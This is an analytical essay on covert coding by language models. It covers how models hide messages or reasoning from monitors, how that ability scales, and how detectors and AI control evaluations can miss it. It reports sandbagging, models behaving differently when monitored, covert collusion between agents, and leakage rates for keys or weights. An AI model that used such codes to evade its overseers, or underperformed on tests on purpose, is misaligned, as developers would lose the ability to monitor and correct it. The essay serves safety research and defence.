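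Paraphrasing gives a more direct test of a model's normal reasoning. If the model has hidden useful information in its choice of words, rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should make the model's answers worse. Anthropic paraphrased Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems and found no loss of performance. The useful information was therefore in the meaning that survived the paraphrase.

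This is good evidence that Mythos Preview solved those problems without relying on a code that rewriting would destroy. It is weaker evidence against codes that survive rewriting, as some of the signals did in Dineen and colleagues' security game. It also doesn't show what the model could do if it had a reason to conceal its steps, because the problems were ordinary mathematics and gave it no such reason.

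Training might give a model such a reason by rewarding it for reasoning that looks good. Anthropic says it generally avoids this. But during Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of its training, a technical error exposed chains of thought to the reward process in 8% of episodes. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected how the model reasons.

A model also needs to avoid mentioning what it is trying to hide. Anthropic calls this secret-keeping and treats it as a separate ability from reasoning without legible text. Remembering a password takes no complicated reasoning, but when Anthropic told recent Claude models never to reveal one, none could reliably keep it secret through long conversations with another model that was trying to extract it. A model might be able to solve a problem without writing out the steps and still reveal what it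 is hiding in its chain of thought.

Anthropic expects Mythos Preview to do considerably worse on tasks with many dependent steps when it has to do them covertly rather than openly. Anthropic makes an exception for tasks that may need little sequential reasoning, such as subtle sandbagging. To deliberately score slightly lower on a test, a model may only have to choose a wrong answer, which doesn't require a hidden chain of thought.

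## Does the ability grow as models improve?

How well Karpov's scores for year-old models such as Claude Opus 4.5 apply to today's models depends on how fast the ability grows from one generation to the next. Scores have risen in several model families, but the experiments cover too few generations and differ too much from one another to show how covert coding changes with general capability.

### What a fair comparison would need

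To show that covert coding ability grows with general capability, researchers would have to test many models and plot the share of secrets that reach the receiver undetected against a capability measure unrelated to hidden messages, such as an average score on mathematics, coding and reading tests. They would have to give every model the same secrets, cover task and monitor, and put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each.

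The receiver should stay the same too. In Shirnin and Kudelya's word game, each model wrote for a copy of itself, so a higher score could come from better writing, better reading or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score and was also best at reading other models' signals, so part of its lead probably came from better reading. Dineen and colleagues had all five senders in their security game write to GPT-5.6 Sol, which removes this problem but gives Sol the advantage of writing to a copy of itself. Pairing every sender with every receiver would avoid both biases.

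A single score also combines several quantities that can move in opposite directions. Let a be the share of trials in which the model agrees to try, b the share of those attempts that it finishes, c the share of finished messages that the receiver reads correctly, and d the share of those that the monitor lets through. Then

share of secrets that get through = a × b × c × d

Suppose an older model has values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.8, and a newer one has 0.4, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.95. The older model gets 36% of its secrets through and the newer one 29%. The score falls because the newer model refuses much more often, even though its messages are easier for the receiver to read and less likely to be stopped.

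### Older and newer, weaker and stronger

Two experiments allow comparisons within a model family. Karpov gave 28 models the same hidden tasks and coding scheme. Shirnin and Kudelya tested a weaker and a stronger model from each of three families. The table gives their scores after the inspector's filtering; guessing would score at most 25%.

| Experiment and family | Older or weaker model | Newer or stronger model | Change in points |
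|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov, Claude Opus (first and last of three versions) | 43% | 55% | +12 |
| Karpov, Claude Haiku | 9% | 20% | +11 |
| Shirnin and Kudelya, Gemini | 64% | 92% | +28 |
| Shirnin and Kudelya, Qwen | 5% | 37% | +32 |
| Shirnin and Kudelya, DeepSeek | 37% | 23% | −13 |

Opus and Haiku, Anthropic's large and small models, gained about the same number of points in Karpov's average accuracy. In relative terms, Haiku improved much faster, since its accuracy more than doubled while Opus's rose by just over a quarter. But Opus removed 21% of its errors and Haiku only 12%. With so few versions to compare, how fast the models appear to improve depends mainly on the measure chosen.

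OpenAI's newer models scored below its older GPT-4.1 in the same test because they refused more often, so the lower scores don't show that OpenAI's models are losing the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any of them, got nearly every secret past the monitor in Dineen and colleagues' game without being asked to write in code. A model that refuses an explicit request to hide something may still hide it when the task rewards doing so.

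Karpov's figures also measure only how well models carry out a scheme someone else supplied. GPT-4 was already good at this in 2024, though it often failed to agree with a copy of itself on which encoding to use. So a rise in Karpov's scores is good evidence that Claude models are getting better at executing codes, but weak evidence that they are getting better at improvising them.

The word game does test improvisation, but its comparisons between models are harder to interpret than they look. Shirnin and Kudelya don't attribute the gaps between models to scale, because the developers haven't disclosed the size of every model. The Gemini models also come from different releases, 3 and 3.1, so later training may explain as much of their gap as size does. With 300 word pairs for each model, luck is very unlikely to account for any of the three differences. But three families are a small sample.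 If the stronger model were equally likely to come out ahead or behind in each family, it would still come out ahead in at least two of the three half the time.

In the Qwen family, the weaker model scored about 20 points below chance and the stronger one only 12 points above it, so most of the 32-point gain came from no longer doing worse than chance. Gemini is the only family in which both models clearly communicated, and even there the weaker model, unlike the stronger one, sometimes ran out of tokens.

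### Running out of tokens

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the weaker model in its family because it often used up its 2,500 tokens before it had written both descriptions. Shirnin and Kudelya set that limit after trials without one, in which successful attempts nearly always ended well before 2,500 tokens and longer ones were stuck in loops, so a somewhat larger limit would probably have helped few of V4 Pro's attempts succeed. Its failure to settle on a method was a real weakness in this game, at least with these instructions.

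V4 Pro succeeded on 24% of pairs before filtering, but that score doesn't measure how good its signals were when it did produce them. It could have finished the texts for only a quarter of the pairs and almost always succeeded on those, which would make it about as skilled as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It could also have finished the texts for 62% of the pairs and succeeded on 39% of those, the same rate as V4 Flash overall. We would need the share of attempts it finished to tell these cases apart.

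Token limits can distort a comparison between generations in either direction. A newer model may consider more schemes before choosing one, and so reach a limit that an older model does not. Or it may settle on a scheme faster and appear to have learned to write better codes. Testing each model at several limits would show whether a higher limit would still raise its score. Shirnin and Kudelya used the models through services that did not let them control how many tokens went to reasoning, so they could not reserve enough for the descriptions.

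### Refusing and underperforming

Researchers can leave out refusals and report success only among attempts, but a model may agree to only the easier or more innocent-looking cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used this kind of rate when it tested whether models could act without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time and succeeded in 45% of the remaining trials. Counting refusals as failures lowers the 45% to 16%. Earlier models succeeded in under 15% of their attempts, so the size of the improvement depends on whether refusals count as failures and, if they do, on how often the earlier models refused.

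AISI's test of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off shows that a model can still refuse after its outer protections are removed. For a covert-code experiment, it is best to publish the refusal rate, the success rate among attempts and the overall success rate together. The success rate among attempts is closer to what the model can do, while the overall rate is closer to what a user making the same request would see.

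Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for than refusal, because the model appears to be trying. The law firm CMS wrote in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) that AISI had found models could underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found in its December tests that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model hid its skill at covert codes, but does not establish that any did.

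A model would usually have to recognise a test before it could underperform on purpose, and recent models seem to recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from Anthropic's audits of its own models. Investigators examined each model's internal activity for signs that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

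An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model failed on purpose in every trial where awareness of the test affected its choices, and did its best in the others. If the share of trials it failed on purpose rose from 32% to 43% while its true success rate rose from 40% to 60%, the measured rate would rise from 27% to 34%, a gain of seven points instead of 20.

The effect could also be the opposite. A model that thinks an experiment is a harmless game may be more willing to cooperate, so its score would overstate what it would do elsewhere. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The audits covered many kinds of behaviour, so even a good estimate from them might not apply to covert codes.

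### Equal prompts and unequal effort

Giving every model the same prompt does not mean making an equal effort with each, because wording that helps one model may confuse another, and a prompt that researchers have refined on one model will tend to favour it. For example, Dineen and colleagues' security scenario came from a study of Sol pairs, so it may suit Sol better than the other senders, including Anthropic's, although nobody has tested this. A fairer method would be to try the same number of prompts on each model, choose the best prompt for each, and then measure the models' scores on new secrets.

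Even then, the researchers may not control everything the model reads. Shirnin and Kudelya note that the companies hosting the models can add hidden instructions or other processing. A difference between two generations might come partly from a change in those instructions.

Scoring can similarly favour some models. Tailor and colleagues' checking program, for example, at first missed patterns that Gemini used. A program built to detect older models' patterns will underestimate a newer model that uses different ones, so researchers would need to look for new patterns every time they added a model to the comparison.

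### When the monitor improves as well

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. This depends on the monitor as much as on the system, and developers tend to upgrade both. A steady detection rate could therefore conceal large changes on each side. With invented detection rates:

| | Older monitor | Newer monitor |
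|---|---|---|
| Older sender | 30% | 70% |
| Newer sender | 5% | 30% |

A company that replaces the sender and the monitor together sees 30% before and 30% after, even though the older monitor now misses nearly everything. The company might wrongly conclude that covert coding had not improved. The change down a column shows how much the senders have improved, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows whether a company that keeps its monitor up to date is any safer.

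The word game has one such column, because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, inspected all seven senders' texts. Shirnin and Kudelya reviewed 100 of its decisions by hand and found them consistent with its instructions. But the inspector looked only for obvious markers, so the column gives almost no evidence of which senders could escape a monitor that was searching for a code.

The steganographic gap is another way to account for a monitor that changes over time. It compares two equally capable readers, one who knows the code and one who doesn't, and both can improve together. Anwar and colleagues measured the gap for six kinds of hidden channel in summaries of loan applications, and the reader who knew the code did 27 to 52 percentage points better. A test based on paraphrasing the summaries found nothing in two of the six channels, so researchers who tracked successive models with that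 test alone could miss a steady improvement in those two.

The gap has its own weakness as a way to compare model generations. The uninformed reader had trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, which were short and used bullet points. In one channel, the coded summaries were long, analytical and full of hedging, so the reader faced an unfamiliar style as well as a code. New models often write differently from old ones, and a reader trained on the old style might do badly for that reason alone. To compare generations, researchers would have to retrain the uninformed reader on each new model's uncoded writing.

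### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish some evidence, mostly in system cards, which describe the tests done on a model before release, and in separate risk reports. Two of Anthropic's risk reports list steganography tests alongside sabotage tests as evidence on the company's claim that a model could not undermine the assessment of its own alignment. In one of them, Anthropic also considers whether sandbagging could distort the results, so it recognises that a low score may not mean a low ability.

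According to the Indian brokerage Upstox, Anthropic reported no evidence of systematic steganographic reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, though the model could do some computation outside its visible reasoning. This finding covers the model's ordinary reasoning and doesn't show what it could do if a task called for a code.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, a broader category than covert codes. The limitations it lists for this argument include that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that they might change suddenly with scale. If they did change suddenly, reassuring results from earlier models would give little warning.

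According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a section on evasive abilities and another on how well the model can control its chain of thought. Such control would help a sender avoid mentioning its secret, but the sender would still need a convention that the receiver could read. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, so tests of ability on one should largely apply to the other.

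Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are absent from Karpov's comparison and from Shirnin and Kudelya's, and neither was one of the five senders in Dineen and colleagues' security game. The drawing experiment tested the slightly older Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but not earlier Claude or GPT models. Opus 5 played the security game, with mixed results. Its system card describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release when Opus 5 came out.

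A closely related ability, solving mathematics problems without written steps, has grown much faster than anything in the table above. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those estimated to take the student about six. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

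These abilities are different from devising a covert code, but they could make one easier to use. If models prepare a hidden sequence before they start writing, as Karpov suggested, those that can do more unwritten reasoning should manage longer sequences, and the sharp drop Opus 4.5 showed at 16 digits should occur at greater lengths in newer models. Better unwritten reasoning could also make encoded reasoning unnecessary, because models would not need to write down any steps.

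### Threshold or steady rise

The results so far don't establish that the ability appears at a threshold or that it rises steadily. A threshold would appear as a long stretch of poor scores followed by a jump, and a steady rise as similar gains for similar increases in capability. Scores from two models in a family can't distinguish these patterns, because a straight line and a sudden step both fit any two points. Scores from the three Opus versions are consistent with steady improvement in using a supplied scheme, but three versions are too few to rule out a later jump.

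Some results look like jumps. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28 points higher than the next model in the word game, and in Dineen and colleagues' game GPT-5.6 Terra nearly matched Sol while Luna did no better than guessing. But neither experiment includes a plot of scores against an independent measure of capability. If Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable than the other six models, its score could lie on a smooth curve, with a gap because no models of intermediate capability were tested.

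The way researchers score a message can also turn gradual progress into an apparent threshold. Suppose the hidden phrase has ten letters, the model places each one correctly with the same independent probability, and only a perfect phrase counts:

| Letters placed correctly | Perfect phrases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A modest-looking improvement from 80% to 99% per letter takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. The match ratio would have revealed the improvement in advance.

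Learning a code through feedback can produce the same effect, because a pair that narrowly fails to settle on a convention still scores close to chance. A small improvement in how consistently a sender reuses its phrasings could therefore turn many failures into successes at once. Opus 5 and its receiver established communication in three of ten games, so its successor might need to be only slightly better to do so in most games.

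## How reliable are the detectors?

Whether a detector can catch a covert code depends on the information it has. In one security game between two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, Dineen and colleagues found the same stock phrase in every update about one connection and a slightly reordered version in every update about another. Either phrase would look ordinary in a single update. A monitor with access to the whole exchange could detect that a few phrases recurred, but this could be a code or just a writer's habit. If it also had a record of which connection the customer's agent blocked each time, it could detect that each phrase went with one action.

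With eight rounds of such records, the receiver identified 95.6% of the findings in Sol's final updates and 96.2% of those in Terra's. A monitor that ran the receiver's model on the same records should do equally well if it knew what to look for. The receiver knew that it had to pick one of four connections, but a monitor may not know what the secret is about.

### The limit on reading the text alone

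Some codes would defeat any monitor that had only the text, however capable it was. The standard way to measure this, which Christian Cachin proposed in 1998, is relative entropy. It compares how likely each possible text is to come from an innocent writer and from a writer using the code. If these probabilities are P(x) and Q(x) for a text x, then

D = Σₓ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they diverge. When D is zero, a monitor can only guess whether a text is covert or innocent.

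Suppose an innocent writer chooses between two equivalent phrases, using the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. A sender hiding one bit in that choice uses each phrase half the time, so D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. If covert and innocent messages are equally common, a monitor's best strategy for a single message is to call the first phrase innocent and the second covert. This correctly classifies 60% of innocent messages and 50% of covert ones, or 55% overall. No monitor's accuracy on such a message can exceed ½ + ½√(D/2), which here is also about 55%.

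A monitor that reads 100 messages from the same writer can count how often each phrase appears. It should find the first phrase about 60 times if the writer is innocent and about 50 times if the writer is sending a code, so a threshold of 55 will classify the writer correctly about 84% of the time. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so a difference that is nearly undetectable in one message can become obvious in 100. But if the sender of a code also uses the phrases in a 60/40 ratio, with no other pattern, the relative entropy is zero for each message and for all 100 together.

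The sender gives up very little capacity by doing this. According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), a perfectly secure system can carry almost as many bits as the source's entropy if each choice depends on a limited number of earlier ones and the text is long. A 60/40 choice has 0.97 bits of entropy, compared with 1 bit for an even choice.

### What perfect concealment requires

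In 2023 Christian Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and their colleagues announced an algorithm that hides messages in realistic text, images or audio with perfect security. According to Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes*, an outsider might see that an AI had generated the text but could not tell whether it contained a secret. A language model gives the algorithm an explicit probability for every possible next word, so the algorithm can preserve those probabilities exactly. Human writing isn't predictable enough for this.

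A coupling is a way of matching secrets to texts that leaves the overall frequency of each unchanged. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) includes a proof that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. In the paper's setting, the sender and receiver have already exchanged a private key over a secure channel. The sender can hide data without a key if the data already look like random noise, but the receiver must still know how to extract and interpret them.

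These schemes show that undetectable messages are possible, but not that a model can improvise them. The schemes need a purpose-built program to control the random draw that selects each word. When a model writes normally, it supplies the probabilities and separate software makes the draw. To get the same result through word choice alone, the model would have to estimate its own probabilities precisely and match them over a long text while encoding the secret. It would also need a partner with the same method and, usually, a key.

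*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that even the purpose-built 2023 program sometimes decodes bits wrongly and requires so much computation that it is hard to use with a full vocabulary. A model that can run code could use such a program to avoid some of the difficulty of improvising a code in prose, but running a program is a different skill.

### Why there is no agreed sample of innocent text

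Calculating relative entropy requires the probabilities of innocent text, and researchers have no agreed sample of language model reasoning from which to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting one is circular, because researchers would first have to know which texts contained no code. Nor can researchers use a sample from another model, since normal reasoning varies with the model and its training. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes used odd words in its chain of thought, and it is unclear whether these were harmless or an attempt to encode its reasoning.

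The same problem affects false alarm rates. To measure them, an experimenter needs messages known to be innocent. Messages the sender wrote without a secret are a reasonable substitute in a controlled game, but they may differ in style from what the model writes in real use.

The steganographic gap needs no sample because it compares how much a message helps readers who know the code with how much it helps readers who don't. Even a perfectly secure message will produce a gap if it helps only the informed reader with the chosen task. Anwar and colleagues also connect the two approaches. If the task is to say whether a message is covert, and the informed reader always can, the normalised gap equals 1 minus the total variation distance between covert and innocent text, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the 60/40 example the distance is 0.1, so the normalised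 gap is 0.9.

### Does the gap rise and fall when it should?

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap on codes they had planted, because they considered models' own ability to use codes too rudimentary. In the simplest test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on mathematics and other problems. One copy of the model then saw the original reasoning, while another saw a version with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were.

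Another test used trained models that had to track a series of coin flips without writing "heads" or "tails". One model had learned two codewords for the results and another had learned four. With a reader that knew none of the codewords, the gap was 0.70 for the two-word model and 0.92 for the four-word model. With a reader that knew two of the four-word model's codewords, the gap was only 0.29. The reader lacked two codewords in both the 0.70 and 0.29 cases, so the number of missing codewords would not have predicted how much it could understand.

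The uninformed reader also did better when it reasoned for longer. Anwar and colleagues made it keep reasoning about the two-word model's text until it reached a set number of tokens. As they raised that number, the reader worked out the codewords more often and the gap shrank, even though the text was the same.

A more advanced model isn't always a better reader, however. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found smaller gaps when the uninformed reader was another GPT-4.1 than when it was a GPT-5 model. The GPT-4.1 reader may have shared habits with the writer that helped it decode the text, or the newer model's safety training may have made it less likely to try.

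The size of the gap depends on the task. The cipher changed letters but not numerals, so a reader could often find the answer to a mathematics problem in otherwise unreadable reasoning. When the task was to predict that answer, the gap stayed below about 0.15 even with every word in cipher. The gap rose sharply with the amount of cipher when the task was to say whether the same reasoning mentioned being tested.

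A harmful signal may also produce no gap because anyone can read it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications negatively if the applicant was English and positively if the applicant was Welsh, without mentioning nationality. The summaries conveyed the bias openly, so the trained model and an untrained one both predicted the biased decision from them about 88% of the time. The untrained model had started from a lower accuracy, so it gained more and the normalised gap was −1.

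Even if both readers perform perfectly, the test can in theory miss hidden information in two ways. First, the hidden bit might indicate only whether the right answer matches a signal that the receiver will see next week. Neither reader has that signal during the test, so the bit is useless to both and the gap is zero, but the receiver can work out the answer once it sees the signal. Second, Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a message can carry a secret that produces no gap on any of them but does on another task. Adding tasks can therefore reduce the number of secrets that escape detection but can't eliminate them.

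### Paraphrasing as a test for codes

Paraphrasing is another way to look for a code without a sample of innocent text. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anwar and colleagues. The developer takes the model's correct reasoning on a set of problems and has another model paraphrase it. The developer then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well on new problems, the developer concludes that any code in the reasoning wasn't necessary for success.

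This conclusion assumes that the paraphrase removed the code. To test whether paraphrasing does this, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to use six codes in loan summaries, then applied two paraphrasers. The light one followed instructions adapted from Anthropic's method, and the aggressive one was instructed to disrupt every kind of hidden signal it could. The table shows how often a model that knew the code still predicted the loan decision correctly after paraphrasing. Before paraphrasing, it was always correct, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

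| Where the code was | After light paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting of headings | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting of lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of word | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 50% | 52% |
| Topics covered | 100% | 95% |
| Slant given to the facts | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser fully removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive paraphraser disrupted all four codes carried by the text's form but barely affected the two carried by its meaning. A paraphraser that preserves the meaning also preserves any code in that meaning. Mathematical reasoning may leave less room for a meaning-based code than a loan summary does.

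A fall in performance is also hard to interpret, because the paraphraser may have damaged the content. Another model compared samples of the originals and paraphrases, and judged that the light paraphraser had preserved the content 97% of the time and the aggressive one 84%. In one case, the aggressive paraphraser relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the figure, making them 12 times as large. It also tended to blur details that counted against an applicant. On summaries with no code, it cut a reader's accuracy on rejected applications from 67% to 59% and raised it on accepted ones from 71% to 74%.

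The steganographic gap detected all six codes, but the comparison favoured it because Anwar and colleagues knew which decision the codes revealed and had a reader trained to decode them. Unfamiliar style also accounted for part of the 52-point gap for the heading code. When the uninformed reader first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut the gap to about 35 points. Rewriting did not help with the code in the choice of topics. Those summaries included invented risks that misled the uninformed reader but that the informed reader knew to ignore.

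### Comparing the partner with an outsider

A detector can also measure the receiver's behavior. Kevin Denamganaï tested this approach in October 2026 in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*. If a code lies in a message's wording, rewording the message should change what the receiver does but not what an uninvolved agent does in the same position.

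The agents, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash, were three sellers and three buyers in a simulated market. One seller sent a remark about the market each hour, and in some markets a letter pattern in the remark told a second seller whether to hold or lower its price. Denamganaï supplied the code and scripted the remarks, so the models improvised nothing. After the markets closed, he tested the second seller, the partner, as follows:

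1. He took the prompt that the partner had received in a given hour and collected five replies to it from the model.
2. He replaced the remark with a paraphrase and collected five more.
3. He sorted the replies into lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the price, and calculated the total variation distance between the two sets. If the partner held every time with the original but lowered in four of five replies to the paraphrase, the distance would be 0.8.
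4. He subtracted the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged prompt, because a model's replies vary even when nothing has changed.
5. He repeated all this with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that had the partner's role and the public history but not its private instructions or notes, and subtracted the outsider's result from the partner's.

Each of the five conditions had ten markets. The monitor in the last two columns was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the messages and judged whether there was collusion.

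| Condition | Partner minus outsider | Flagged from one seller's messages | Flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Covert code | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Covert code with a stated intention | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

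The behavioural test clearly separated the conditions with a code from those without one. The 95% confidence intervals were all above 0.29 with a code and at or below 0.10 without one. For the last condition, the lower figure in the range comes from hours when the stated intention agreed with the code, and the higher figure from hours when the two conflicted.

The monitor did much worse. When it read only the first seller's messages, it flagged nothing. When it read everyone's, it flagged 75% of the markets with a code and 97% of those without. Some of these alarms had a basis, since the other sellers discussed price floors openly even when nobody had told them to collude. But the monitor never identified the pair using the code.

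Denamganaï reports one score for each condition, averaged over 40 hours of trading, so the study gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for the behavioural test on a single market. Choosing a cut-off score for flagging individual markets would require data from more markets. Even a detector that raised no alarm in 30 innocent markets could have a false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

The test cannot catch sellers who collude through a shared reward without using their messages. It also cannot catch a code in the meaning of the messages, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning intact. It could also fail if the sellers expected the test and found a way to authenticate messages.

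The choice of outsider matters for improvised codes. If two copies of a model share a code because the same choices stand out to both, the outsider, being another copy, may react to the code too, which would shrink the difference between partner and outsider. An outsider from a different model family might avoid this. If the pair learned its code from past rounds, the outsider must not see the records the partner learned from, or it may learn the code as well. Denamganaï proposes using several outsiders with different amounts of shared history and different models, which could also help show where a code came from.

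### One covert message in 10,000

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alerts if covert messages are rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is covert, and a monitor flags 80% of covert messages and 1% of innocent ones. In a million messages:

- 100 are covert, and the monitor flags 80 of them.
- 999,900 are innocent, and the monitor flags about 9,999 of them.
- Of about 10,080 alerts, 80 are true, or roughly 1 in 126.

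Catching the other 20 covert messages would barely change this ratio. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.008% for half of the alerts to be true. To show that a rate is below 0.01%, an experimenter would need to run the monitor on about 30,000 innocent messages without a false alarm.

Having a second monitor review the alerts can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 64 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, both monitors are likely to flag the same odd-looking messages, so more false alerts would remain.

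The partner-outsider test requires too many model replies to run on every message. Denamganaï's full procedure took 46 replies per message, which would be 46 million for a million messages. Running it only on the 10,080 alerts would take about 464,000. Anwar and colleagues similarly suggest screening with statistical methods that need little computation and using the steganographic gap for closer examination.

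Checking whole exchanges can help even more. Suppose the million messages come from 20,000 pairs of agents that exchange 50 messages each, and two of those pairs produce all 100 covert messages. The monitor will flag about 40 messages from each covert pair but an average of only one message for every two innocent pairs. If it raises an alert only when a pair has at least ten flags, it will almost certainly catch both covert pairs and raise no false alerts.

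This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. If the monitor mistakes an innocent pair's writing style for a code, it may flag nearly everything the pair writes. Counting flags also won't catch a pair that leaks one damaging fact in a single message.

### When a message passes a weak monitor

Giving a monitor access to earlier messages, outcomes or the receiver's behaviour can't lower its best possible detection rate at a given false alarm rate, because it can always ignore the extra information. A message that passes one monitor may still be easy to catch for one with more information. This applies to the updates in Sol's games, which passed a monitor that could not see earlier rounds, and to the descriptions in the word game that passed a casual inspector. Only a result such as zero relative entropy rules out detection by every monitor that reads the same text, and even then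 a monitor that watches the receiver may succeed.

A real monitor may fall short of this ideal. When Claude Haiku 5.5 read every seller's messages, it had more information but flagged almost every market. Experimenters therefore have to test the stronger monitor on innocent messages too.

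## What follows for safety tests that count on catching leaks?

A covert code that gets past a monitor is most serious when a developer relies on that monitor to justify using a model. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026) defines AI control as a family of techniques for stopping an AI with malicious goals from subverting its operator's intent. A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it. A developer with a good result can argue that the model is safe to use without proving that it is well intentioned.

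Evaluators choose a harm, have a model attempt it many times and count how often the safeguards catch the attempt. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, explain that such tests measure the monitor's miss rate, the share of harmful attempts it fails to flag. If the harm is a leak, the miss rate is useful only when the leaks in the test resemble those a model would attempt in real use. A monitor can notice a password pasted into a message, but it has nothing to notice when a model leaks a secret by choosing one faithful summary of a public report over another. A monitor could therefore catch every open leak in a test and still miss a leak of this kind.

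Evaluators make a similar assumption when they test agents one at a time. Makins and colleagues note that control research usually studies a single agent, while real deployments run many. A company might give one agent a secret and another internet access, reasoning that neither can leak the secret alone. This works only if the monitor detects the first agent passing the secret to the second.

### From accuracy to bits

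To find out how serious a leak is, evaluators need to know how much information each message carries. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets, the receiver is right with probability a, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other secrets. The receiver's guess then reveals

bits per message = log₂ K + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂((1 − a)/(K − 1))

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the secret, which is 2 for four secrets. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that remains because the guess may be wrong. At 25% accuracy they cancel the first term exactly, so a receiver that guesses at random learns nothing.

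The table applies the formula to results from the security game of Dineen and colleagues. The last column gives the receiver's chance of being right divided by the 25% expected from guessing.

| Recovery accuracy | Bits per message | Messages for a 128-bit key | Accuracy relative to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (established codes after rewriting) | 0.14 | 945 | 1.8 times |
| 75% (worst game with rewriting throughout) | 0.79 | 162 | 3 times |
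| 87.5% (the other two such games) | 1.26 | 102 | 3.5 times |
| 98.8% (no rewriting) | 1.88 | 68 | 3.95 times |

At 98.8% accuracy, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take at least 68 messages. If the receiver can test the key on a locked file, 64 may be enough, the same number it would need if it made no mistakes. If it misread one of the 64, it would have only 64 × 3 = 192 alternative keys to try.

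Assuming that the receiver's errors are spread evenly is cautious. If it only ever confuses C with D, a guess of C still rules out A and B, so its guesses carry more information than those of an equally accurate receiver whose errors are spread evenly. The true figure for 98.8% accuracy is therefore between 1.88 and 2 bits.

Rewriting established codes removed about 93% of the bits per message, but the receiver was still 1.8 times as likely to be right as someone guessing. For a long key, bits are the better measure because the receiver needs every part. For a secret that does harm as soon as someone acts on it, such as which server is unguarded, the chance of a correct first guess matters more. For an ideal receiver, this chance is Dineen and colleagues' quantity V, which researchers who study information leakage call the posterior one-guess vulnerability.

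The 68 messages don't include those used to develop the code. Sol's pairs played 60 rounds first, so a key would take about 128 messages in all if they needed every round. The pairs also learned signals for four network connections, so to send a key they would have to reuse those signals for parts of the key and agree on the order of the parts. The experiment did not test whether they could do this.

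### Limits on volume

The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Leaking them at 1.88 bits per message would take more than four trillion messages. If each message were about 100 characters long, the messages would total about 425 terabytes, over 400 times the size of the weights.

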